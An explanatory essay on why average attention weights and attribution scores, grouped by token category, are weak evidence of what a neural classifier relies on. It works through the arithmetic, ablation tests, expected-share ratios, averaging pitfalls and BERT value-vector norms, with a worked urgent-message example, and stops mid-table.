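# Average attention and attribution as evidence of what a classifier uses

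## What an average attention table shows and what it is taken to prove

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a message "urgent" or "not urgent". Neural classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, and inspecting those numbers does not show why a particular message was labelled urgent. Researchers therefore score the parts of each input by how much they seem to matter, then average the scores over kinds of part or kinds of input. The result is usually a short table, with rows for nouns, verbs and punctuation, for example. Many readers, and some published papers, interpret the largest figure as showing what the model relies on most.

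Claims about what a classifier uses are usually based on attention weights. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey, describes attention as "focusing on the more significant components of input phrases". The arithmetic behind the weights supports a weaker claim than this description, which implies that a table of attention shows how significant each part of the input is.

### How an attention classifier reaches its score

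A text model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. (An image model cuts a picture into small patches and treats them the same way.) It represents each token j by a vector h_j, a list of numbers. An attention layer then gives every token a raw score z_j and turns the raw scores into attention weights with a function called softmax:

a_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

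The weights a_j are never negative and sum to 1 over the input. The layer also computes a value vector v_j from each h_j, and its output is the weighted sum Σ_j a_j v_j. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) gives a more general form of this definition, in which softmax is one of several ways to normalise the weights.

The simplest attention classifier has one such layer and produces one number. A learned vector q, the query, supplies the raw scores: z_j = q · h_j. A second learned vector w converts the weighted sum into the classifier's score f:

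f = w · Σ_j a_j v_j = Σ_j a_j (w · v_j) = Σ_j a_j s_j

Here s_j = w · v_j is the token's score, the value f would take if all the attention weight were on token j. A positive s_j pushes f towards "urgent" and a negative one pushes it away. The classifier flags the message when f passes a threshold.

Each token has a weight a_j, which sets its share of the sum, and a quantity s_j, which sets the direction and strength of its pull. An average attention table records only the weights. Mean pooling shows how much this leaves out. A classifier with this design skips the query and gives each of n tokens the same weight, 1/n. Its attention table would list only the relative lengths of the message parts, yet the classifier would still distinguish urgent messages from others, entirely through the s_j.

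### Attention probes

Working systems use this formula almost unchanged. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal vectors of a larger model without changing that model; *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses the term in this sense. An attention probe is a probe with the score f = Σ_j a_j s_j, where the h_j are vectors from inside a language model. The write-up *attention probes*, published with code by the research group EleutherAI, traces the design to a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

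McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained an attention probe to spot conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probe reads layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and has two learned vectors, one for the weights and one for the token scores. It performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, with roughly a millionth of the compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compute several attention sums in parallel and add the results to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that softmax weighting raised too many false alarms on long inputs and designed variants to address this. Their findings informed the probes that Google runs in the public versions of Gemini. Later in 2026, Bajwa and Poesio, in *Probing and Steering for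 Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained attention probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy, and *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) applies the design to false statements. However, plain mean pooling did better than attention in the monitoring test of *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026).

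These probes may determine which conversations get a closer look, so people want to know what the probes respond to, and they can inspect the attention weights. EleutherAI calls the weights "sometimes illuminating" and gives the example of a probe trained on short biographies, which attends to gender-related words. With every probe of this kind, however, the weights are complicated to interpret because, by the middle of a language model, the vector at one token already contains information from the tokens before it. A large weight at a word's position therefore applies to all the information in that vector, which may include a good deal from earlier in the text.

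### Attribution, ablation and reliance

An attribution is a score for each part of an input, meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. Attention weights are one candidate. A gradient score is the derivative of the output with respect to the part, which measures how fast the output changes when the part's numbers change slightly. Integrated gradients averages these derivatives along a straight path from a blank baseline input to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when the part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, is the change in the output from deleting only that part.

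Attribution methods can give different results on the same data. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares them on artificial sentences and finds that they rank different words and different sentence positions highest. A table of average attributions therefore depends on the choice of method as well as the model.

A model relies on information in an input to the degree that its output would change if someone removed or altered that information, a definition that uses none of these scores. Measuring reliance therefore requires an intervention. The standard one is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input or the model, running the model again, and measuring the change in the output. If the predicted class changes, the ablation has produced a decision flip. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, a probe rated a harmless question as high-stakes. The question came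 from someone who had gone through the emergency exit doors to fetch a food delivery. When the researchers deleted the word "emergency", the rating changed to low-stakes, which shows that the decision on that message depended on that word.

Leave-one-out is a series of small ablations, and Shapley values combine many ablations. Attention weights and plain gradients come from the intact input.

### Averages over parts and averages over examples

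In this literature, "category" has two meanings. One is the part category, a kind of input part such as punctuation, a subject line or an image patch. *LayerCake* (2025) sorts the tokens of a set of test questions into punctuation, conceptual words and function words, and averages attention within each category. It reports that in a 32-layer Llama model, punctuation receives most attention in layers 0 to 4, after which attention shifts towards the conceptual words. Scores other than attention weights can also be averaged by part category. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of grammatical gender in Occitan, averages leave-one-out effects by part of speech and obtains +0.0026 for nouns, +0.0010 for determiners and −0.0001 for punctuation.

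An example category is a kind of whole input, such as a class label, a document type or a group of patients. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) tested whether a classifier of French news articles had learned the articles' subjects or the house style of particular newspapers. He ran integrated gradients on 199 articles and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each of seven news desks. None of the lists contained a token that identifies a publisher. Sobhy treated this as supporting evidence. He also masked the publishers' tokens and retrained the classifier with far fewer articles from *Le Monde*, the largest source, and its performance on unseen outlets barely changed.

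Either kind of average describes the model's general behavior. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate over that question, call this a global explanation, as opposed to a local explanation of one decision. A reader who concludes from a category average that "this message was flagged because of its subject line" has moved from a global explanation to a local one.

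### Three claims that one table may have to carry

Suppose a table reports that punctuation receives 30% of a model's attention. Someone may cite the table for that figure alone, as evidence that punctuation contributes a lot to the sums inside the model, or as evidence that the model's decisions depend on punctuation. Papers easily switch between these claims because "the model focuses on punctuation" can describe all three.

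An average attention table shows where a model's attention goes, as long as the arithmetic is correct. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) calculates a token group's share by adding up the attention weights on its tokens and averaging over all layers and heads (a head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a layer). The shares of all groups sum to 1, and the paper presents them only as descriptive indicators. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) computed such shares for a small Llama model writing 200 replies to people who described an emotional experience. Fixed template text, including the system instructions, received 44.7% of the attention, the marker that opens every input received 34.8%, the reply so far received 14.7%, and the person's words received 5.8%.

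The opening marker carries no information about the person. It comes first and this kind of model attends only to the current and earlier positions, so the vector there is the same in every conversation. Reading the attention figures as a ranking of influence would therefore be misleading, because it would make the marker seem six times as important as what the person wrote. Bollepally and colleagues do not read them that way; they write that attention shows allocation and that only interventions could establish influence.

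An input's contribution is what it adds to a sum inside the model, which is its weight times its value vector, or a_j s_j in the simple classifier. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) partly measures this by multiplying the average attention on a position by the length of the vector that the head writes from that position. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) reports that nouns, verbs and proper nouns contribute most to a sentence's vector, and punctuation far less. A sentence's largest weights and highest token scores can fall on different words. In one request that McKenzie and colleagues plotted, the word "jammer" had the token score that pointed to high stakes, but the largest weights fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe rated the request low-stakes.

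A large contribution from one part of the input doesn't show that the classifier relies on that part. Another part may supply the same information, so the decision would stay the same if either one were removed. And because language models mix information across positions, a contribution at one position may come from a word at another.

People usually want to know what a classifier's decisions depend on, and papers regularly make claims about this from scores alone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, observes that a model's attention concentrates on certain tokens and infers that its text is "strongly dependent on these few tokens". *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) makes the same kind of inference from gradients. It averages absolute derivatives for a classifier that sorts prompts by subject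 area, and concludes that the classifier "relies heavily on" the tag for unknown words, such as code identifiers and stock tickers. A large derivative shows that small changes in that feature move the output, but it does not show what would happen without the feature.

*Look on Demand* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, gave text tokens an average raw score about 2.5 times as high as image tokens, and concludes that the image tokens "exert minimal influence on the generation process". The paper's appendix tests this more directly by running the model on 232 school science questions with and without the picture. Without it, accuracy fell from 92.67% to 68.10% when the questions came with a written hint, and from 81.90% to 57.33% when they did not. In each case the model got 57 fewer questions right, so removing the picture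 changed at least 57 answers, about a quarter of the total. Zhang and colleagues stress that the model stays well above chance without pictures, which is true, but the pictures' influence is not minimal. Tokens with high attention weights can also matter little. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares attention weights with the results of ablating image tokens and shows that many tokens with high weights are unimportant.

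The most direct comparison comes from *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), which studied Laya, a classifier that picks one of several answers to a question about a text. Each answer option has a short name and a one-sentence description, and Laya scores each option at a marker token in front of it. The researchers moved every name onto another option's description, so that the name and description pointed to different answers. On 320 such questions, a version of Laya they had trained further followed the misplaced name 66.9% of the time.

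In the middle layers, the markers gave 27.4% of their attention to the question. They gave far less to their own option's name, an average of 12.3% even in the six layers where it received the most. Yet when the researchers blocked attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 of 28, the model followed the misplaced name only 16.2% of the time. Blocking attention to the question changed that rate by less than 3 points, whichever layers they chose. For this behaviour, then, the average table ranks the two in the wrong order. The test blocks only the direct route, so the question might still reach the markers through other tokens, and the evidence covers one architecture and synthetic questions. Groups of layers with more attention to names still tended to show larger effects of blocking, with a rank correlation of 0.73, although the groups overlap. Across the 448 individual heads,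 the correlation between attention to names and the effect of removing the head was 0.01.

### A classifier that flags urgent messages

An invented case, small enough to work through by hand, has the same structure. A company runs a classifier of the simple form f = Σ_j a_j s_j over its incoming messages. Every message has a subject line, a body and a footer with contact details and a legal notice. The classifier flags 100 messages as urgent. For each of them an analyst adds up the attention weights of the tokens in each part, and then averages over the 100 messages:

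| Part of the message | Average attention |
|---|---|
| Subject line | 0.40 |
| Body | 0.40 |
| Footer | 0.20 |

Each row is a part category, and the 100 flagged messages together form an example category. The table can be taken to show that the classifier uses the subject line and the body equally, and the footer half as much. An auditor might then object that the footer's contact details and legal notice supply a fifth of the grounds for calling a message urgent.

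The analyst has measured where the attention goes. If each part were a single token, a message would show these weights whenever the subject line and the body had equal raw scores and the footer's raw score was lower by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. That calculation doesn't use the token scores s_j, so the footer could be pushing the classifier strongly towards "urgent", pushing it away, or having no effect. The analyst also hasn't run the classifier on a message without its footer, or checked whether the 100 messages fall into groups that the average hides. The tempting reading may be correct, but testing it requires measurements that aren't in the table.

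## Computing the category averages

In the table for the urgent-message classifier, the footer received a fifth of the attention, but the table didn't include the footer's length. Suppose that each of the 100 flagged messages has 100 tokens, with 10 in the subject line, 50 in the body and 40 in the footer. The average weight per token is then 0.04 in the subject line, 0.008 in the body and 0.005 in the footer. The subject line and the body each received 0.40 of the attention in the first table, but the subject line received five times as much per token.

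Two tables of category averages can both be arithmetically correct and still rank the categories differently. Whoever computes a table has to decide whether to add or average the scores, what to compare the result with, whether to average within each message first, how to combine heads and layers, which tokens to leave out, and how to treat negative scores. Most of these choices can change the ranking, yet papers often describe them in a single sentence of an appendix.

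### Totals and means

Let message i have n_i tokens, of which n_i(C) belong to category C, and let a_ij be the attention weight on its token j. The category's total share is

A_i(C) = Σ_{j in C} a_ij

and its mean weight per token is A_i(C) / n_i(C). For attributions, a score takes the place of the weight.

A category's total attention or attribution grows with its number of tokens, so a common category can rank first even if each of its tokens gets very little. The mean removes this effect, but it doesn't show how much the category gets altogether, and a rare category can rank first.

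Two studies of parts of speech produced different rankings. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* ranks parts of speech by total score, which puts nouns, verbs and proper nouns first, and its chart shows only those with more than 2% of the total. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) ranks them by mean score per word. Interjections, such as "oh", come first in all three of its language models, and adpositions, such as "of", come last. The studies also differ in their models, texts and attribution methods, so the choice between total and mean may not explain the whole difference. But interjections are rare in most writing, and a rare category can have the highest mean while its total is too small to pass a 2% cut-off.

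Some methods use a mean without calling it one. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) compares attribution methods on models that process a document's text, layout and image together. It adds up the scores within each group, which is a word or an image patch, then multiplies the sum by the size of the smallest group divided by the size of that group. The result is the group's mean times a constant, which is meant to stop large groups from gaining importance through size alone. A word of three tokens that each score 0.3 has a sum of 0.9 and a scaled score of 0.3, the same as a one-token word that scores 0.3, even if the longer word really does add three times as much to the output.

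### The share expected from token counts

A total is easier to interpret next to the share that the category would get if every token had the same weight. This expected share is n_i(C) / n_i, and it is exactly what a mean-pooling classifier would give. Dividing the actual share by the expected one gives a ratio, often called enrichment:

E_i(C) = A_i(C) / (n_i(C) / n_i)

| Part of the message | Tokens | Expected share | Average attention | Ratio |
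|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Body | 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Footer | 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The footer's 20%, which the auditor objected to, is half the share its length alone would give it. This comparison does not show whether the footer affects any decision.

*DIDO* (2026) describes a robot-control model and uses this ratio. The model has 29 special tokens trained to represent the robot's gripper, the object it handles and the interaction between them. These tokens make up 5.74% of those available to the part of the model that chooses actions but receive 33.9% of the attribution, a ratio of 5.9.

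The ratio for a category with expected share p can't exceed 1/p, so ranking categories by this ratio favours rare ones. The limit is 17.4 for the tokens in *DIDO* but only 2 for the body of an urgent message. The comparison group also includes the category itself. Measured against the average of the other tokens only, each of the 29 tokens in *DIDO* receives about 8.4 times as much. A single ratio also doesn't show differences within the group, where 17 tokens represent the object's appearance and the other 12 track the object, the gripper and how they interact.

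Expected shares matter most when a paper compares conditions with different token counts. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* compares two versions of a driving model, one that writes out its reasoning before choosing a direction and one that chooses first and explains afterwards. Visual tokens receive 17.96% of the attention in the reasoning-first version and 30.15% in the decision-first version, which the paper describes as attention shifting back to vision. But the decision-first version has no reasoning text to attend to when it chooses, and the share on the model's own earlier output falls from 47.46% to 22.59%. Because the shares sum to 100%, the rest must rise. If the visual tokens and the prompt had kept their old proportions, the visual share would have risen to about 26.5%, which accounts for 8.5 of the 12.2 points. A separate test in the paper, which replaces the camera image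 with a black frame, is better evidence for the role of vision.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the same difficulty in *Seeing is Understanding*. They built a model whose image tokens can attend to the user's question, and measured the average attention from image tokens to nouns. It was 0.24 on questions that test whether the model imagines objects, 0.20 on general questions and 0.08 on college-level knowledge questions. They conclude that the model recognises when a task depends more on knowledge from its training than on the picture. However, the average could also be lower because the questions are longer or have a smaller proportion of nouns. Token counts for each set of questions would be needed to separate these explanations.

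Counting tokens may not be enough to find the right expected share. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated topics. To find which words in the bad advice were responsible, the paper measures how much training raised the log-probability of each of 409,330 tokens. These scores apply to training text, not to a classifier's input, but the counting works the same way. In a Llama model, words that express certainty or play down risk, such as "completely", "safe" and "unnecessary", made up 5.3% of all tokens and 12.9% of the attribution among the top-scoring 1%, a ratio of 2.4 (2.6 in a Qwen model). Medical vocabulary made up 2.9% of the Llama model's tokens but only 0.44% of that attribution.

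The scores also tended to be higher for tokens that were harder for the original model to predict, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Certainty words might therefore score high only because they are less predictable. Masud and Parvez sorted the tokens into five bands by predictability and recomputed the ratio within each band. The median ratio was 1.86 for Llama but only 1.10 for Qwen. When they also subtracted each response's average score, the medians fell to 1.49 and 0.77. The simple ratio had suggested the same finding in both models, but this better comparison supports it only for Llama.

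### Averaging by message or pooling tokens

With more than one message, the analyst can compute the ratio in each message and average the ratios, or put all the tokens in one pool and compute a single ratio. Two messages are enough to show the difference, with digits as the category:

| | Short message | Long message | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 62 |
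| Expected share of digits | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Attention on digits | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The average of the two ratios is 1.75, so digits seem to attract far more attention than their number would suggest. In the pooled messages, digits get slightly less attention than expected, even though they get at least the expected amount in each message. Dividing the average attention (0.55) by the average expected share (0.40) gives a third result, 1.38. A paper could describe any of the three results as "attention relative to token frequency".

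The pooled figure falls below 1 because attention weights sum to 1 within each message, so the average weight is smaller in longer messages. In the long message, every token gets 0.01, digit or not. In the short message, a digit gets 0.25 and any other token 0.0625. The long message supplies 60 of the 62 digits but only 40 of the 48 other tokens, so its small weights lower the digit average more than the average for other tokens. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

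Averaging by message gives each message equal influence, so it suits claims about a typical message. However, it hides the fact that most digits in the collection get no extra attention. It is also sensitive to short messages, because a 10-token message with all its attention on one digit has a ratio of 10. Pooling gives each token equal influence and hides what happens in short messages. For attention weights, averaging by message is usually the better default, because a weight of 0.01 means something different in a 10-token message than in a 100-token message. Message length matters less for leave-one-out scores because they measure a change in the classifier's output.

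The ratio is undefined for a message without digits. An average of ratios has to skip such messages, so it describes only the messages that contain digits. A total share includes the messages without digits and counts each as 0.

*BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, first averages the scores of a token that occurs several times in one record. A diagnosis that appears 20 times in a patient's record therefore counts no more in the final average than one that appears once. This stops a few long records from dominating the average, but it hides any effect of repetition, which may indicate a chronic illness.

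### Averaging over heads and layers

The simplest summary of a large model's attention is an average over all heads and layers, which *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* uses. This average is the same whether two heads each split their attention evenly between the subject line and the body, or one attends only to the subject line and the other only to the body. It also weights every head equally, however much each affects the output. Laya, the classifier that Khan and colleagues studied, has 448 heads. If one head moved all its attention from elsewhere to the option names, average attention to them would rise by 0.22 percentage points, even if that head determined the answer.

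*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry, 2025) notes that researchers have found attention weights averaged over heads to be unreliable estimates of a token's influence. The paper instead proposes learning how to turn attention weights into attributions.

Averages over layers hide changes with depth, such as the shift from punctuation to conceptual words that *LayerCake* found.

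Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, compute the averages separately for each layer and show how much the heads differ. They trained language models with standard attention and with two alternatives. The first, the Differential Transformer, is an earlier design that subtracts one set of attention weights from another, so weights can be negative. The second, their own design, averages several sets of raw scores before applying softmax. They sorted tokens into four categories: special tokens and punctuation, content words, function words, and a remainder with numbers, symbols and interjections. For each head, they added up the attention on each category and averaged the totals over 1,600 text samples.

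The standard model gave most attention to special tokens and punctuation. In most cases the two alternatives had a much larger standard deviation across heads, which suggests that heads in the same layer attend to different kinds of token. Reporting only the average over heads would have hidden this difference. Because special tokens and punctuation share one category, a reader can't tell whether the attention goes to the marker at the start of the text or to commas.

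Kobyzev and colleagues then applied a softmax to the four category averages, so that the figures would sum to 1 in every model, including the one with negative weights. In a standard model the four averages already sum to 1, and a second softmax keeps their order but pushes them closer together. Shares of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 would become about 0.38, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, so the largest category would appear to have about twice the attention of the smallest when it actually has fourteen times as much. A category with all of the attention would get only 0.48, and one with none would get at least 0.17.

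### Leaving tokens out

Many models put a large share of their attention on tokens that carry little content, such as the separator token in the language model BERT. Analysts often remove such tokens from the table, which can raise the remaining shares considerably. In the small Llama model that Bollepally and colleagues studied, the person's words received 5.8% of the attention. Their share rises to 8.9% when the opening marker is excluded, and to 28.3% when the fixed template text is excluded too. All three figures are correct for the same weights, but they use different totals.

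In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical models that take an image and a written report depend too much on the report. They set the weight on the beginning-of-sequence token to zero before dividing attention between text and image, because that weight would otherwise distort the comparison. They illustrate the result with a single chest X-ray and describe this part of the study as qualitative. Their main evidence comes from swapping reports and images between patients.

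Setting the opening marker's attention weight to zero in the analysis doesn't change the model, which may still need the marker. Kobyzev and colleagues cite earlier studies that found attention to the first tokens crucial to a language model's performance. A table without the marker shows more clearly how the model divides attention among the words, but it hides how much attention goes to the marker instead.

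Other filters remove rare tokens. The average score of a token that occurs once is that one score, so rare tokens can reach the top of a ranking by chance. *BiPETE* includes only tokens that appear in at least 1% of the records in each group it compares. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) averages scores over all patients in its test set, sets the average to 0 for tokens at or below a chosen frequency, and lowers it for other uncommon tokens. These rules make rankings more stable, but a diagnosis found in 1 record in 500 could decide the prediction every time it occurs and still not appear in the *BiPETE* ranking.

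Filters had an especially large effect in a study of persuasion in Ukrainian wartime memes. In *UkrMeme*, Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova (2026) computed a relevance score for each word of a meme's text, then dropped common function words, punctuation and one-character words. They kept at most five words per meme, and never more than the number of words the model had named when asked to explain its answer. Another language model then sorted the remaining words into categories such as named entities, emotional language and neutral content. The resulting percentages are based on word counts, so a word that barely made the list has the same weight as the highest-scoring one. Punctuation couldn't rank high however much the model used it, although exclamation marks, for example, might well matter to a model that looks for emotional appeals.

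### Signed, absolute and positive scores

Unlike attention weights, scores from most attribution methods can be negative. If a token scores +0.5 in one message and −0.5 in another, its signed average is 0, which makes the token look irrelevant. The average of its absolute scores is 0.5, which reflects their size but not their direction, so a token that scored +0.5 both times would have the same absolute average.

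*Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) plots token scores across many legal texts. Most scores are close to zero, and very common words such as "the" and "a" tend to have negative scores. Among larger scores, with absolute values between 0.10 and 0.25, those for "v" are often negative, while those for "court" are more evenly split between positive and negative. A signed average would therefore understate how often "court" gets a large score, because its positive and negative scores would partly cancel.

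Absolute averages have a different weakness, because they also keep random errors from canceling out. Suppose each of the 40 footer tokens scores +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their absolute scores add up to 0.40, as much as a single subject-line token that scores +0.40 in every message. So a long category can look important even when its scores are small and meaningless.

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use both kinds of average. They wanted to shrink large sets of sensor data by keeping only the channels (each channel is one series of measurements) that matter to a fast classifier. For channel j with score A_ij in recording i, they compute

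|(1/N) Σ_i A_ij| and (1/N) Σ_i |A_ij|

where N is the number of recordings. They keep only the channels that rank high on both. The first formula gives low values to channels whose scores change sign from one recording to another, and the second finds channels with large scores of either sign. On real data the method removed 80–90% of the input while accuracy stayed comparable, so it works well for choosing channels. As a description of what the classifier uses, it would leave out a channel that pushes strongly in different directions in different recordings. Some cancellation also comes before either formula, because A_ij is itself a signed average over the time points in a recording. A channel that scores +0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second gets 0 on both measures.

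Another option is to keep only the positive scores. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) does this to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what it is told. The prompts combine a question with an authority's biography and claim. The paper's Authority Share Index is the sum of positive integrated-gradients scores on the authority text, divided by the sum of positive scores on the authority text and the question. The index leaves out the fixed wording of the prompt.

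Suppose the authority text has one token at +0.6 and another at −0.5, and the question has one token at +0.2. The index counts only the positive scores, so it is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which suggests that the authority dominates. With the negative score included, the authority text adds 0.1 to the answer's score and the question adds 0.2, so the authority's share is a third. The paper analyses negative scores separately in an appendix, and a reader needs both analyses. The index also treats 0.5 as an equal contribution regardless of how long each text is, so a longer biography can raise it by having more tokens.

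*BiPETE* divides a token's average score among patients whom the model correctly identifies as having a disorder by its average among patients whom the model correctly identifies as not having one. If the two averages have opposite signs, it drops the token as inconsistent. But a token that raises the predicted risk for one group and lowers it for the other may be among the most informative in the record. The ratio also doesn't show whether a remaining token raises or lowers the predicted risk, since averages of 0.4 and 0.2 give a ratio of 2, and so do −0.4 and −0.2.

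Using finer categories can sometimes keep positive and negative attributions from cancelling in the average. For example, a high result on a laboratory test can raise the predicted risk, while a low result on the same test can lower it. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* splits each test's results into low, moderate and high, with boundaries at the 30th and 70th percentiles, and averages each group separately.

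### What to report with the table

A category table should come with at least the number of inputs and tokens, the unit of averaging, the expected share of each category, and a measure of spread. For the urgent-message classifier, the table covers 100 flagged messages. Each has 100 tokens, with 10 in the subject line, 50 in the body and 40 in the footer, so the expected shares are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The analyst added up the weights in each category within each message, including every token, and then averaged the totals over messages. If the model had several heads or layers, the analyst would also state how the table combines them. For signed attributions, the analyst would give both the signed and the absolute averages.

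The measure of spread needs a label because it can be taken across heads or across messages. Kobyzev and colleagues average over their 1,600 samples and then give the standard deviation across heads, which doesn't measure how much the samples varied. For a claim about flagged messages, the analyst needs the standard deviation across messages, which indicates whether the footer gets about 0.20 in most of them or much more in some than in others.

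## Checking whether attention weights measure contribution

In f = Σ_j a_j s_j, token j contributes a_j s_j, so the attention weights a_j measure contribution only if s_j is about the same for every token. In large language models, s_j varies a good deal and is often smallest for the tokens that receive the most attention.

### Attention to separators in BERT

The best-known case involves BERT, a language model from 2018 whose input has a separator token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia. Most had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so the separators would receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10 of 12, they received over half, more than 30 times that share.

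Clark and colleagues found evidence against the idea that BERT uses the separators to store a summary of each passage. To build such a summary, heads would have to attend to the whole passage from the separator's position, but more than 90% of the attention from there goes to the separators themselves. They also found heads that attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. For words that aren't nouns, it mostly attends to the separator.

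Clark and colleagues then computed the derivative of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where BERT starts attending heavily to the separators, the derivatives for that attention are very small, so changing it slightly would hardly affect BERT's predictions. They suggested that attending to a separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing.

The derivative has a simple form. If a head's output is y = Σ_j a_j v_j and L is the loss, then

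∂L/∂a_j = (∂L/∂y) · v_j

The derivative of the loss with respect to an attention weight is small if the value vector v_j is short or points in a direction that makes little difference to the loss. The derivatives alone don't show which is true of the separators.

### The length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the value vectors. They wrote the output of a head at position i as

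y_i = Σ_j a_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is the previous layer's output vector at position j. The learned matrix W_V and vector b_V turn it into a value vector, and a second learned matrix, W_O, converts the result to the size of the model's main vectors. The usual description of attention applies W_O after the sum, but applying it to each term first gives the same result. The output is therefore a sum of transformed value vectors f(x_j), each multiplied by its attention weight a_ij. Kobayashi and colleagues measured each token's contribution by the norm (length) of its term, a_ij ‖f(x_j)‖.

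They used 992 sequences from the data of Clark and colleagues. The weights showed the familiar pattern, with high attention to the classification token, the separators, and periods and commas. Once they multiplied by the norms, the contributions of all these tokens were generally small. Weight and norm partly cancelled each other, most strongly for the separators:

| Token category | Rank correlation between weight and norm |
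|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

This supports the no-op explanation and shows how it works: the heads attend to a token whose value vector is short.

A table of weights by part of speech will tend to overstate the contribution of common words such as "the" and "of", even if it leaves out special tokens and punctuation. Weight and norm are almost unrelated for ordinary words, but Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the norm depends on how common a word is. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its average norm was 0.75, which means that rarer words tend to have longer vectors, while the correlation between frequency rank and average weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which a table of weights leaves out.

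A translation test provided some independent support for the norms. Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English model to guess which German word corresponds to each English word, and compared the guesses with a reference set of correct pairs. Guesses based on norms were more accurate than those based on weights.

### Averages of products

An analyst might try to correct an attention table by multiplying each category's average weight by its average norm. This gives the average contribution only if weight and norm are uncorrelated. For weights a and norms n over any set of tokens,

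mean(a n) = mean(a) × mean(n) + cov(a, n)

This follows from writing each weight as mean(a) + a′ and each norm as mean(n) + n′, where a′ and n′ are deviations from the mean. Multiplying these out gives four terms. The two that combine a mean with a deviation average to zero, which leaves the product of the means plus the average of a′n′. That average is the covariance, which is negative when high weights go with short vectors.

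Two tokens are enough to show the size of the error:

| | Weight | Norm | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Second token | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.175 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

The product of the averages is 0.175 × 1.1 = 0.1925, which is 2.4 times the true average contribution of 0.08. The covariance, −0.1125, accounts for the difference. Ranking the tokens by weight also gives the wrong order of contribution, since the first token has six times the weight of the second but contributes less.

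Dividing the equation by the product of the means gives the relative error:

mean(a n) / (mean(a) × mean(n)) = 1 + r × CV(a) × CV(n)

Here r is the ordinary correlation, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The error is serious only when both factors vary a lot and are correlated. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found an average CV of 0.22 for the norms within a head, which is moderate. Combining heads causes a larger problem. In most heads, a high average weight on the separator goes with a short vector, or a low weight with a long one. An analyst who averages the weights over heads and then the norms over heads loses this pattern. To keep it, the analyst has to compute each token's contribution in each head before averaging.

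The same thing can happen within one part of an urgent message. In that classifier, a token's contribution is a_j s_j, which can be positive or negative. Suppose the footer starts with a dividing line, a single token with a score of 0 that receives 0.15 of the attention on average over the flagged messages. The other 39 footer tokens share the remaining 0.05, and each has a score of 2. Multiplying the footer's average token score of 1.95 by its attention of 0.20 gives 0.39, but its actual contribution is 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.10.

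With the contributions of the other parts added, the analyst's table looks like this:

| Part of the message | Average attention | Average contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
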